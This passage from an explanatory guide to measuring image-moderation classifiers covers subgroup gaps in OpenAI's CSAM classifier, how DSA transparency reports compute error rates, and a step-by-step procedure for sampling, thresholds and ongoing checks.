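The gap is probably too large to be chance. Even if the group had only 100 images, the margin of error on 61.3% would be about ten points. The cause is less clear, because images in the group might also differ from the others in the children's ages, the lighting or the share that are AI-generated. Comparing images of the same type and age group would help separate these explanations.

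Rodriguez and colleagues qualify their result, saying that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected "if the test set is true to life". They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so measuring performance by skin tone might show a different pattern. OpenAI depends on data from other organisations, and classifiers trained on another collection, such as the UK's database of abuse images, probably have different gaps.

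Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless praise OpenAI for publishing the figures and expect it to investigate the cause. Other classifier developers don't publish model cards, so nobody outside can tell whether their classifiers do better. A buyer who rejected OpenAI's classifier because of this gap and chose a competitor with no published figures might end up with a larger gap. Other tools may well have similar problems. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* describes research involving the University of Bristol that found existing CSAM detection tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

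The way a classifier works may also affect which children it misses. François and colleagues distinguish models trained on confirmed abuse material from systems that combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The combined systems can fail when a child's face isn't visible, and they will make more errors on any group whose ages they estimate poorly. Vendors often don't disclose which approach they use, so buyers have to ask.

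Setting a separate threshold for each racial group would be a poor remedy because it would require guessing the race of everyone in every upload. A lower threshold for all images would catch more of the unsafe images that are now missed but send more harmless ones to reviewers. More varied training data is a better long-term solution. Until a developer provides it, a team can add safeguards that don't depend on the classifier, such as user reports.

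According to ROOST, the classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. A video service could run it on single frames, but recall might be lower than on still images when frames are blurred or the abuse is visible in only a few seconds of a clip.

A subgroup report needs false positive rates as well as recall. Leu and colleagues found that LAION's detector flagged harmless photographs of women far more often than those of men, which a table of recall alone would not have shown.

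### What platforms' error rates measure

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) should, in principle, provide error rates from live use. The European Commission lists "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated moderation among the things companies must report. Companies report at least once a year, and very large platforms report twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

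Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes a common template in which platforms report the share of decisions they made with full or partial automation, along with indicators of accuracy. They break figures down by content category, country and month. A category such as nudity can include text and video, so its error rate may not be specific to image classifiers.

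The phrase "error rate" can also cover quite different calculations. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, users appeal against 50 removals and the platform reverses 15. The platform also has people recheck a random 200 of the removals, and they find 20 mistakes. It could then report any of these figures:

| Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Reversals / all automated removals | 1.5% |
| Reversals / appeals | 30% |
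| Mistakes / randomly rechecked removals | 10% |

The random recheck gives the best estimate of how many removals were wrong. Dividing reversals by all removals counts every removal that wasn't appealed as correct, so a platform could improve its figure by making appeals harder. Dividing reversals by appeals tends to overestimate the error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. All three calculations cover only posts that the software removed, so they estimate one minus precision and don't measure recall.

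Published reversal figures can therefore be misleading. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems. Those roughly 50 million reversals are enough to show that appeals are worth having. But 30% is not the error rate for automated image removals, because the figure covers all kinds of content and accounts, and decisions by people as well as software.

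The error rates of different platforms aren't directly comparable. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. A platform that bans all nudity could report fewer errors than one that allows nudity in art, even if both used the same classifier, because its rule is easier to apply.

Outside appeals bodies provide some evidence about harmful content that platforms leave up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six social networks, including some over posts that users think should have come down. Euronews (2026) reports that the centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up potential hate speech, 74% of Instagram's, 61% of Facebook's and 58% of YouTube's. These are shares of disputed decisions, so they don't measure how much hate speech each platform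 misses. The disputes also aren't limited to images.

Euronews also reports that Facebook wrongly removed a Czech photographer's images under its rules on adult nudity. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but cases like this can help find gaps in a policy. A buyer could collect similar pictures and add them to a test set.

### From trial run to regular checks

These steps suit most categories of unsafe image, but not child sexual abuse material, which a company must never collect or keep for testing. The company should follow the law on reporting and preserving such material, and rely on tests by authorised organisations.

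1. Run the classifier on live uploads for a week or two without letting it block anything. Label a random sample of the uploads without looking at the scores. With 10,000 images and a prevalence of 0.1%, expect about ten unsafe ones, which means the true prevalence is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. The same sample gives a much better estimate of the false-positive rate. If it is about 1%, the margin of error is 0.2 points. Most uploads are obviously harmless, so at five seconds each the labelling takes about 14 hours.
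2. Add extra images from each score band, including those below any threshold the team is considering. For each band, multiply the unsafe share in the sample by the total number of images in the band, then add up the results. A simple average of all the labels would be wrong, because the team has deliberately taken more images from some bands than others.
3. Set a threshold for each category from its own table of bands. Write down how many wrong flags the team would accept to catch one more unsafe image, so that the next person can tell why the threshold is where it is.
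4. Send uncertain cases to people, and let them see the surrounding text if the policy takes it into account. Have people check confident flags too before anyone closes an account or reports a user to the police.
5. Give a random share of reviewed images to a second reviewer who can't see the classifier's score or the first decision. If reviewers often disagree, rewrite the policy before changing the threshold.
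6. Report recall and the false-positive rate by subgroup, with the number of images behind each figure. Useful subgroups include skin tone, age, sex, and whether the image is a photograph, a drawing or AI-generated. With only 20 unsafe images in a group and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is nearly 18 points, so small groups need extra sampling.
7. Keep appeals separate from the random checks. Reversed decisions are good material for finding mistakes but a poor basis for an error rate.
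8. Track the share of images flagged and the share of flags that reviewers confirm, by category, every week. Also keep a fixed set of labelled images and rerun it after each update. If the scores on the fixed set change, someone has changed the model or its settings. If they stay the same while the share of flags doubles, the uploads have probably changed.
9. Repeat the random sample every few months, and sooner if the company adopts a new image generator, opens the product to a new group of users or changes its policy. Deliberate evasion lowers performance further, so treat recall measured on ordinary uploads as an upper estimate for people who are trying to get past the filter.
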